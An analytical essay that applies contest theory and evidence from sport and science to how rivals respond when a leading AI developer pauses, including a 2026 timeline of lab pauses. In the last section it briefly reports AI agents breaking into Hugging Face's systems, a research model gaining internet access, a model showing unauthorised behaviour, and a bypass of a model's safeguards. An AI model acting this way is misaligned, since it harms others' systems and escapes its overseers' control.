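Strong bidders in the experiment could also play safe because they knew that the prize was worth at most 16 to anyone else. Favourites often lack this information. A favourite unsure whether its rival's limit is 16 or 40 has no obvious safe bid. It might gamble on a low bid, as the theory suggests, or spend far more to be sure of winning. An experiment with known valuations can't show which it would do.

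In the Berlin experiment, a computer barred the strongest bidder at random and the prize was still worth the same to the others, so they had no reason to infer anything about the prize from the removal. When a favourite withdraws by choice, its rivals may wonder whether it has learned something about the prize. Their response will then combine the effect of weaker competition with the effect of any change in what they think the prize is worth.

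## Evidence from sport and science when a star is absent

Leading golfers appear to score slightly better in tournaments that Tiger Woods misses, though later researchers doubt how firm that finding is. When an eminent life scientist dies, outsiders publish more in the scientist's field and former collaborators publish less. Both findings bear on the effort of the contestants who remain, but they leave out the star's own effort, so they can't show whether total effort rises.

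### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Tiger Woods dominated the PGA Tour, the main American professional golf circuit, in the early 2000s. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared other golfers' scores in tournaments with and without him. The player who takes the fewest strokes over four rounds wins. When Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament.

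A simple comparison of averages would greatly exaggerate the effect of Woods's absence. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, report that the top 20 golfers other than Woods averaged 1.6 strokes under par (the standard score for a course) when he played and 7.6 under when he didn't. Much of that gap is probably because Woods entered tournaments on harder courses. Brown's method, which Babington and colleagues follow, compares each golfer's scores on the same course in different years and adjusts for the weather, the prize money and the strength of the other entrants. In the same data, this method reduces the gap to about 1.1 strokes.

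The table shows the estimated number of extra strokes when Woods plays, by world ranking. The last two columns come from Babington and colleagues, who first matched Brown's choice of tournaments as closely as they could and then added others she had left out.

| Golfers | Brown | Closest replication | More tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, top 20 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| First round, 21 to 200 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
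| First round, unranked | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Whole tournament, top 20 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Whole tournament, 21 to 200 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Whole tournament, unranked | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

An effect of about one stroke matters at the top because fewer than two strokes separate first place from second on average, according to a passage of Brown's article quoted in the blog post *The Superstar Effect* (2012). In the same passage, Brown also analyzes regular events without the majors, the four most prestigious tournaments. In regular events, the first-round effect on top golfers is 0.54 strokes, but the whole-tournament effect on the top 20 is no longer statistically significant.

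The prizes help explain why the effect is largest among the best players. The winner of a PGA tournament receives 18 percent of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8 percent, and about half of the entrants receive something. A golfer who can't beat Woods still has a reason to try for second place, unlike the weak bidder in an all-pay auction with one prize. Woods hardly matters to golfers further down, because the prizes for fortieth and forty-first place differ by less than $1,000.

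Brown also estimated the effect in prize money. If every ranked golfer had played one stroke better against Woods, his winnings between 1999 and 2006 would have fallen from 54.4 million dollars to 48.4 million. An average ranked golfer who alone scored one stroke better in every tournament with Woods would have won only about 28,000 dollars more, compared with total winnings of 3.4 million over the eight years.

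Brown uses this small return to explain why golfers might not bother to overcome the effect. But Woods can discourage them only if the return is noticeably higher when he is away, and his absence moves any other golfer up by one place at most. For most of the field, that is a weak incentive. If the effect is real, either golfers respond to small changes in what they can win, or something besides prize money affects their play.

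### Separating Woods from the courses he chose

The main difficulty with the comparison is that Woods chose which tournaments to enter. If he tended to skip an event in the years when its course was easier, the others would score better in his absence for that reason alone. Comparing scores on the same course doesn't fully solve this, because conditions change from year to year. An early critic on the blog The Sports Economist argued, in *Tiger in the House*, that Brown should have measured course difficulty more finely.

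The star doesn't choose which courses to miss when an absence is unplanned, such as one due to injury. Unplanned absences are therefore closer to the removal in the theorem, where only the list of contestants changes. If the absence comes at short notice, the others have already trained, so they can adjust only their effort during play.

According to Brown, the effect was large when Woods was particularly successful and disappeared when he was playing relatively badly. This pattern fits discouragement better than it fits his choice of courses alone. Rivals have less reason to give up against a star who is losing, but Woods still chose his tournaments during a slump.

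Scores measure performance, which can get worse without any loss of effort. Golfers might take more risks to catch a strong leader, or play worse under the attention that Woods attracted. Brown found no evidence for either explanation. If players had been taking more risks, their scores would probably have varied more from hole to hole when Woods was present, but Brown found no significant increase.

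### The dispute over the golf results

Connolly and Rendleman (2008) studied Woods's effect on other golfers before Brown's article appeared, and Babington and colleagues describe the 2008 findings as similar to Brown's. In a 2014 comment, however, Connolly and Rendleman argued that Brown's results did not hold up. Babington and colleagues report that the results changed when Connolly and Rendleman added missing tournaments and when they allowed for unobserved conditions affecting everyone in the same tournament.

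The second objection is that the data contain less evidence than the number of scores suggests. If the greens happen to be unusually fast in a year when Woods plays, more than a hundred golfers will score badly together, and treating their scores as separate pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. Brown had about 35,000 first-round scores, but they came from only 269 tournaments, and Woods was either present or absent in each. She allowed for links between the same golfer's scores during a season, and wrote in a footnote that grouping the scores in other ways gave similar findings.

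Babington and colleagues tested both ways of grouping the scores, separately and together. For the top 20 over a whole tournament, they estimate 1.09 extra strokes in the larger sample. When they allow for both shared conditions and links between a golfer's own scores, the 95 percent range is about −0.9 to 3.1, which includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as Brown's. Even with Brown's own grouping, her estimate of 1.36 is not quite significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test.

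The first-round result for top golfers holds up better. In the closest replication, it remains significant at the 5 percent level whichever grouping Babington and colleagues use. In the larger sample, it is significant only at the 10 percent level after allowing for shared conditions, and the 95 percent range runs from almost exactly zero to 1.4 strokes. Their general conclusion that they cannot reject zero effect on highly ranked players is therefore a little too strong for the first round. For golfers outside the top 20, the whole-tournament effect nearly vanishes, but Babington and colleagues lacked the television ratings that Brown had used and suggest that this may explain the difference.

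Babington and colleagues also cite Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009), who used the tour's nearly random pairing of players and found no evidence that golfers did worse when paired with Woods. They ask how there can be a superstar effect if Woods did not intimidate the people playing beside him. But Woods can discourage golfers he isn't paired with, because he reduces everyone's chance of winning. A golfer two groups behind has the same reason to ease off as his playing partner. The pairing result is evidence against intimidation at close range, but it doesn't rule out Brown's explanation.

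### Stars in other sports

Babington and colleagues looked for the same effect among the rivals of three other dominant athletes. Annika Sörenstam won 72 women's golf tournaments, 31 more than her closest rival. Highly ranked golfers scored about 0.6 strokes better over a tournament when she took part, whereas discouragement would have made their scores worse. The 95 percent range runs from about 2.4 strokes better to 1.3 strokes worse, so a discouragement effect of one stroke, like the one they estimated for Woods, remains possible.

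Babington and colleagues studied Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. Maier missed the 2002 and 2003 seasons after a motorcycle accident, which is the kind of unplanned absence that golf studies need. But the researchers pooled races from those seasons with others he missed and with races from years when he was past his peak. Top-ranked men were 1.3 seconds slower in the downhill when Maier raced at his best, on runs that lasted just under two minutes. The 95 percent range extends from 3 seconds faster to 5.5 seconds slower, which is far too wide to detect a difference that would matter in a ski race.

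A more precise skiing result is that men ranked 11 to 50 were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the downhill when Maier raced, and those ranked lower were 8 points more likely. Babington and colleagues suggest that the star may have helped weaker skiers, who can study better skiers' lines during practice runs. The finishers also appear to have been about two seconds slower, though that estimate is imprecise. They may instead have skied more cautiously, since a skier with no hope of winning has good reason to do so.

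Chess researchers can separate a star's effect on games against the star from the effect on games between other players in the same tournament. Bilen and Matros (2023), in *The Queen's Gambit*, call these the direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is always negative in both their theory and their data. This need not mean that players try less hard, because a stronger opponent also sets harder problems.

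The indirect effect is closer to the situation in golf, since the star isn't the opponent in the game being played. In the 2021 version of the paper, Bilen and Matros report that a star makes the other players perform worse when far ahead of them, but better when only slightly ahead. Removing the strongest contestant could therefore lower the others' performance if that contestant was only slightly better.

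Their theory predicts no indirect effect of either kind. To explain the pattern, they suggest that stars can intimidate other players or inspire them to "step up their game". The all-pay auction model leaves out inspiration, so in it, removing even a narrow leader raises the total effort of the remaining contestants if they are closely matched.

### From survivors' effort to total effort

Even a precise estimate of how Woods affected his rivals would not show whether his absence raised total effort. If three contestants value the prize at 51, 16 and 15, removing the first makes the other two work harder in both the all-pay auction and the lottery, but total effort rises only in the auction. An observer who saw only that the other two worked harder could not tell which contest they were in.

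The golf and skiing regressions leave out the star's own results. Adding them would not give total effort, because strokes and seconds measure performance. A test of the exclusion principle would need to measure every contestant's effort directly, including the star's, for example through hours of practice. The star may exert more effort than the theory predicts, as the strongest bidders did in the Berlin laboratory.

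The omission also matters for the advice Brown draws from her results. In the press release *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), she warns sales managers and law firms that hiring a superstar can affect how the rest of a group performs. A firm that avoids hiring one may get more work from everyone else but gives up the superstar's work, and the golf results don't show which is larger.

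### When a star scientist dies

Death removes a scientist permanently, and usually at a time the scientist did not choose. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) studied the fields of 452 star academic life scientists who died prematurely. After a star's death, scientists who had not worked with the star published 8.6 percent more articles in the affected fields on average, while the star's collaborators published far fewer there. Earlier research cited in *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that collaborators' publication rates fell by 5 to 8 percent after such a death. That figure covers all their publications, so their output in the star's own field may have fallen by much more.

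The new articles were unusually likely to be highly cited, and their authors were more often new to the field. These newcomers resemble the third contestant in the all-pay auction, who starts bidding only once the leader is gone.

Losing a star scientist only partly resembles excluding a contestant, because the star is also a source of ideas for collaborators, and perhaps of money and introductions. AI developers might similarly lose a leader's published work to learn from. In the theorem, removing the leader leaves everyone else's valuation unchanged, but losing a star probably makes collaborators' effort less productive. The decline in their output therefore doesn't contradict the prediction that the remaining contestants work harder when a rival leaves.

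The increase among outsiders may also have a different cause. Azoulay and colleagues describe intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, and find that outsiders enter only fields that are less hostile to new ideas. They conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". If a star or the star's allies had kept newcomers out, the star's death would make entry easier as well as remove a strong competitor. Excluding a contestant from an all-pay auction only removes the competitor. Science also has no single fixed prize, since one group's discovery can create new problems for others to solve.

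The percentages alone do not show whether a field publishes more in total after the star's death. Suppose a field produces 100 articles a year, of which the star writes 5, collaborators 15 and everyone else 80. An 8.6 percent increase among the others adds about 7 articles. With the star's 5 gone, the total rises only if the collaborators' output falls by less than about an eighth. If the star instead writes 2 articles, the collaborators 5 and the others 93, the same percentage increase adds about 8, and the total rises even if the collaborators stop publishing.

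## What the theory implies when a leading AI developer stops

The theory predicts that if a leading AI developer stopped for good, its rivals would work harder. Total effort would rise only if that developer had been well ahead and the contest was nearly winner-take-all. The evidence from late 2026 fits a close field better than a dominant leader, and in a close field total effort would fall. The danger of the race is separate from total effort and depends heavily on which developers remain.

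### A dominant leader and a close field

The table applies the formulas for the all-pay auction and the lottery to two made-up cases, one with a dominant leader and one with a narrow leader. The dominant leader has a valuation of 2, so a = 0.5, and the narrow leader has a valuation of 1.03, so a = 0.97. In both cases, the second developer has a valuation of 1 and the third has 0.95. Each entry gives the value before the leader stops, then the value after.

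| Outcome | All-pay, dominant leader | All-pay, narrow leader | Lottery, dominant leader | Lottery, narrow leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.66 to 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.25 |
| Total effort | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 0.93 | 0.78 to 0.49 | 0.66 to 0.49 |
| Resource cost | 50% to 95% | 97% to 95% | 55% to 50% | 67% to 50% |
| Survivors' effort | 0.25 to 0.93 | 0.49 to 0.93 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.49 |

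In the all-pay auction, a dominant leader and a narrow leader each put in 0.50 on average. When the dominant leader stops, its rivals add 0.68, more than it contributed. When the narrow leader stops, its rivals add only 0.44, because they were already competing hard. That replaces 88 percent of the leader's effort, so total effort falls by only 6 percent even though the leader gives up any chance of winning.

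In the lottery, the remaining developers replace 38 percent of a dominant leader's effort and 26 percent of a narrow leader's. Total effort therefore falls much more when the leader stops if luck plays a large part in who wins.

With these two followers, total effort in the all-pay auction rises only if the leader was at least 17 percent stronger than the second developer. The highest single effort rises only if the leader was at least 33 percent stronger.

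The frontier has more than three developers, so each one's departure matters less. If one of five equal developers leaves an all-pay auction, total effort doesn't change. In a lottery, total effort falls from 0.80 to 0.75 of the value each places on the prize, while the effort of the other four rises from 0.64 to 0.75.

### Which case fits the frontier

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, and they stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

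The Decoder, in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, interprets these figures as a sign of much fiercer competition. But the figures count models, and a company that replaces its own best model keeps the lead. In a later table from Epoch AI, which names each model's developer, eight of the 17 changes in the top model up to June 2026 replaced one OpenAI model with another. The lead passed between companies nine times, and OpenAI held it for about 80 percent of the period.

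That record is less clear evidence that the developers were evenly matched than the seven-week figure makes it seem. In an all-pay auction, a leader twice as strong as its nearest rival wins three-quarters of the time, so a moderately dominant OpenAI could have produced much the same pattern. The comparison is rough because successive releases build on each other and aren't separate contests.

The leading models appear closely matched. In Epoch's table, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1. The 90 percent interval around each score is about 6 points wide, so their order is uncertain. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 1.4-point gap between first and fourth equals about five weeks of progress.

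All four models came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Up to the start of August 2026, the best model from any other developer was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 157.3, which put it more than four months behind. In the theory, the gap between the second and third developers matters as much as the leader's advantage. If either of the top two had stopped that summer, the other would have faced noticeably weaker competition.

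The gap had probably narrowed by autumn. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which the public couldn't yet use but which took first place on a rival index, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #192*). On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had since set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score later in the month (Zvi, *AI #195*).

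Users' preferences also suggest a close field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. At that gap, users would prefer the top company's model to the fourth company's only about 53 percent of the time.

However, capability scores don't measure a developer's valuation, which depends on what winning is worth to it and how cheaply it can make progress. Two companies with equal scores can differ greatly in both. Dividing one score by another doesn't give a or b either, because Epoch set its scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150. The scores show who has been ahead and by how many months. They support the narrow-leader columns of the table only if developers with similar results also have similar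 strength.

### One winner, or several

The all-pay auction gives the whole prize to one contestant. In the AI market, several companies earn money at once, and a slightly better model doesn't take every customer. If developers share the market in proportion to their effort, their average rewards are the same as in the lottery, so the lottery columns apply. Total effort then falls even when a dominant leader stops.

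A developer might still treat the race as winner-take-all if it expects the first very capable system to give its owner a lasting advantage. Which of the two rules fits therefore depends on what developers believe about a system that doesn't exist yet, and two developers in the same race may disagree.

The theory also assumes that developers know one another's strength, but they keep much of their progress private. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

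According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and proposed the figures as a measure for pacing AI development. The figures would also let a follower judge more accurately how far behind it was, which could either discourage it or show it that it had a chance.

### Money to race with

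Followers may not have the money to spend as much as winning is worth to them. Suppose neither of the dominant leader's followers can spend more than 0.3. The leader then needs to beat only 0.3, and in one equilibrium total effort is 0.28. When the leader stops, both followers spend all they can and the total is 0.60. Limited budgets lower the totals in this example, but removing the leader still raises total effort.

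Some followers have plenty of money. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from 433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth as much AI revenue as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. If one of the two American companies stopped, the other could better afford to respond than most of the firms behind them, unless investors or a government made up the difference.

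### A leader that comes back

A pause of a few months differs from a permanent removal, because rivals must also consider what will happen when the leader returns.

If nobody can win during the pause, the pause is more like a handicap than a removal, and a handicap can raise total effort more. Suppose the dominant leader pauses just long enough for the second developer to become equally strong. Total effort in the all-pay contest is then 1.00 after the leader returns, compared with 0.93 if it had left for good and 0.75 if it had never paused.

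In a close field, the leader can lose its position by pausing even briefly. At 14 points a year, a developer that makes no progress for two months ends up 2.3 points below where it would have been, which is more than the gap between the first and fourth models in Epoch's table. Its rivals may work hardest during the pause, when they have the best chance of getting ahead.

A leader that stops may also still be hard to catch. If its existing system keeps the prize until somebody passes it, the lead works like a minimum bid. If passing the leader takes an effort of 0.5, the formula for a minimum bid gives a total effort of 0.93 for the two survivors in the all-pay auction, almost exactly what they would put in with no lead to overcome. They give up only if passing the leader takes more than 1, the most effort the stronger of them would put in. A lead that keeps the prize therefore has little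 effect on the survivors' total effort until it is large enough to make them give up.

### What followers learn from the leader

AI followers may depend on the leader, as the dead scientists' collaborators did. One way is through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which some developers do without permission. In October 2026, under a heading about massive fraudulent distillation, Zvi noted that OpenAI had fixed a flaw in the interface outside developers use to access its models.

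If the leader stops improving its models, further progress will become more expensive for followers who relied on those models' outputs. In the dominant-leader case, total effort in the all-pay auction no longer rises if this expense lowers both followers' valuations by about 19 percent or more. The followers still spend 95 percent of the prize, but they make less progress with the money.

Distillation probably helps weaker followers more. If losing it reduced only the third developer's valuation, total effort would stop rising once that developer was less than 82 percent as strong as the second. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be in this position. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

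A leader that stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones takes away much less, since followers can keep learning from them. If it also published its unreleased research, it could leave its rivals stronger than before. A rival that saw the stop as a warning might decide the prize was worth less or the risk greater, which would lower its valuation. The 19 percent limit applies to that case as well.

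### More effort and more danger

If the remaining developers spend more, the most capable system may not necessarily arrive sooner. In the dominant-leader case, removing the leader raises the highest individual effort by 7 percent in the all-pay auction but lowers it by almost half in the lottery. The remaining developers also have to repeat some of the leader's work, so one that is four months behind could work much faster than before and still spend its first weeks or months building something that already exists.

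Danger also depends on how much care a developer takes, which the exclusion principle leaves out. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice. As Emery, Park and Trager describe the model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the best performance wins with certainty. The winner's system then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

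Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.50, 1.00 and 0.95, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The second team has nothing to lose by ignoring safety, so it performs at 1.00. The leader needs to perform only slightly better to win, so it can keep a safety level of about 0.50, and the chance of disaster is about 50 percent. If the leader leaves, the second team needs to beat only 0.95, but its safety level can be no higher than 0.05, so the chance of disaster rises to about 95 percent.

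If the leader's capability is 1.03 instead, the chance of disaster is 97 percent with the leader and 95 percent without it. Removing the leader makes this race more dangerous whenever the second team is closer to the third than to the leader. The percentages come from an extreme assumption about how much the teams hate losing and aren't forecasts.

Emery and colleagues argue that it is also extreme to assume that a tiny advantage in performance guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their two-player model, luck affects who wins, and the loser's carelessness can add to the risk. For most of the values they examine, a more decisive race is at least as dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to bring victory. The danger also grows as the loser's safety matters more, partly because losers tend to be weaker players who take more risks and partly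 because each player relies on the other to be careful.

Emery and colleagues find that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. Players compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may neglect safety when they learn that they are close. Armstrong and colleagues had found that a race among bitter rivals is more dangerous when capabilities are publicly known than when they are privately known. Emery and colleagues find that this is true only when the race is very decisive, and that public knowledge is often safer when luck matters more. A leader's stop would therefore be most dangerous in a decisive race in which the remaining developers knew that they were nearly level.

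### Who sets the level of risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) comes close to addressing removal, because its model allows any number of players. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning a Tullock contest, but the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

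A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in any equilibrium where no player randomises, all players choose the same restrictions. How loose those restrictions are depends only on the player most willing to accept risk in order to win.

Polborn also finds that two competitors are worse than three or more, as long as no player values winning too highly. With many rivals, a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide who wins. A developer with no rivals would choose a safer level than any group of competitors would.

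He doesn't remove a particular player, but we can do so using his formula. Suppose there are three players, and the decisiveness of the contest is 3. Two of them value winning a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and the third, the most reckless, values winning a fifth as much. In the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 11.1 percent. It rises to 12.0 percent if one of the more cautious players leaves, and falls to 6.7 percent if the most reckless player leaves.

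In this example, which player leaves matters far more than the fact that one has left. The result depends on the players settling on the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful when the others are not.

### Models of agreeing to stop

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, models two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

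Both countries accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the expected harm from the extra risk. If the harm is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to go slowly becomes more stable. In the model, neither country can stop. The model also assumes that AGI is certain to arrive, so it can't be used to determine whether a leader's withdrawal would delay AGI.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider unequal competitors whose knowledge builds up over time. The leader shares some discoveries in exchange for the laggard giving up the most dangerous line of research. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy if those countries don't seek weapons.

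When the rewards of winning are high, they find that such a bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind can't threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to share its knowledge. One that is almost level would presumably give up too good a chance of winning by agreeing. Paying the laggard can fail where sharing works, because both sides can foresee that the leader will stop paying once it is far enough ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

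In this bargain the laggard holds back, which is the reverse of a leader's pause. For a leader that wants to stop, the model is a reason not to publish all its discoveries at once, because it can't later use the ones it gave away without conditions to persuade a rival to hold back.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the model closest to one developer stopping alone. Two identical firms advance at a fixed speed until each stops permanently. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would destroy both firms' profits. The risk ends only when both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has built, but earns less as its rival moves ahead.

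A firm whose rival has stopped has to weigh extra profit against extra risk. If one more month of work would permanently raise its profits by 3 percent, with a 2 percent risk of ruin, the firm should continue, but it should stop if the gain were only 1 percent. As the technology advances, the risk eventually outweighs the gain, and from then on each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too.

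If each firm can see at once when its rival stops, neither goes beyond that limit. The first to reach it can stop, knowing the other will follow. If a firm stops earlier, its rival may continue, but only up to the same limit. Because the speed is fixed, one firm stopping alone can't make the other race harder and can affect only how long it continues.

The outcome is worse when firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster because neither wants to stop first. Both eventually stop if detection is fast enough, but each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before doing so itself.

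Doubts about the rival have a similar effect. In a version of the model with constant risk, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

None of these models shows how the other developers would respond if the strongest of several unequal developers were removed. Fudenberg and Koh let one of two equal firms stop, and Gan models a lab that slows down. There appears to be no published model of an AI race that applies the exclusion principle directly, although one may exist.

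### Whether a leader should stop alone

The usual argument against a unilateral pause is that less careful rivals would take the lead. In a close field they could do so within weeks, and the careful developer would lose whatever influence comes with being first. Abraham and colleagues include influence over standards among the advantages of being first. In Polborn's model, a careful developer's departure doesn't make the most reckless player any more careful, and it may make the race slightly more dangerous.

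This argument assumes that the leader is the more careful one, which every leader has a reason to claim. If the leader is the most reckless, Polborn's model supports the opposite advice. The argument also assumes that the leader's presence restrains the others. In Polborn's model, a careful developer can't restrain them by example, because it has to match the loosest restrictions in the field to keep its chance of winning.

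The reply is that a leader's pause makes it easier for those behind to stop. A follower may want to slow down but continue only because it fears falling further behind. Fudenberg and Koh quote two company heads who expressed similar views at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

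If both meant it, someone would still have to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that would work only if the rivals already think further progress adds more risk than profit, can verify the stop quickly, and have enough trust that the others will follow. A rival that still expects a large profit from continuing won't stop just because the leader has.

When several developers trail the leader, one that refuses to stop may be enough to keep the others racing. In the all-pay auction, two closely matched remaining contestants compete almost as hard as if the leader had stayed. If only one developer continues, it has no rival left to beat and can be more careful. The case for stopping first is therefore stronger when the leader can expect all but one of its rivals to stop too.

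The size of the lead affects both arguments. A developer that is a year ahead could pause for months and still be in front when it resumed. If it never resumed, followers who had been holding back would have a reason to compete. A developer that is five weeks ahead would soon be passed if it paused, but its followers are already racing, so its departure would add less to their effort. Large leads are therefore better suited to a pause with a clear end, during which the leader can check its systems for danger without losing its place.

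## What rivals did when AI developers paused or were restricted

At least six times between June and early December 2026, AI developers paused training, held back new models or had to withdraw them. No rival appears to have said publicly that it sped up as a result. Some rivals also slowed down, and the models that others released during the pauses must have been largely finished before the pauses began. But the stops were too short, too partial and too close together to show how rivals would respond to a leader that stopped for good.

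| Made public | Developer | What stopped | How long | Was it ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Less than 12 weeks | Narrowly |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August | About level with Anthropic |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | About level with OpenAI |
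| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | In capability, yes |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version came out after seven weeks | In capability, yes |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Pretraining: at least six weeks, to January | About level with OpenAI |

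Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results.

The last column follows Epoch AI's capability index, on which the gaps were usually smaller than the margin of error. The leader differs on other measures. Three days before OpenAI's September pause began, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. His reasons were commercial: the company was preparing to go public and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters.

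### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government caused the June suspension. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer.

The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) also reported that the company was acting on a government order.

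Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). By 1 September, Anthropic was selling a newer version, Fable 5.1.

This case resembles the theorem in that the order hit a single developer, Anthropic, which was narrowly ahead and did not choose to stop. Rivals therefore had no reason to think that Anthropic had lost interest in the prize. However, the order stopped Anthropic's sales but not its research or its work on the next model, so it worked more like a handicap than a removal.

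After the order, rivals could hope to win Anthropic's customers, but they could also expect the same treatment. Anthropic argued that the government's standard, applied to everyone, could halt new releases across the industry. A rival that agreed would have valued winning less and so, according to the theory, made less effort.

The clearest recorded call for a response came from outside the industry. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that the suspension had affected customers in Britain and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. He pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, but this seems to have been an existing commitment, so it isn't evidence that the order caused new spending.

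### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

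On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI started the large run ten days later and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on 3 September.

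A pause of this kind doesn't necessarily save resources. OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety. OpenAI was putting less effort into winning, but its total costs may not have fallen.

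The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after security tests and repairs. In the account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it resumed because the security work was complete and does not mention competitors.

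During this pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026). OpenAI's customers therefore waited 50 days from the announcement for a newer version and could use the existing models throughout.

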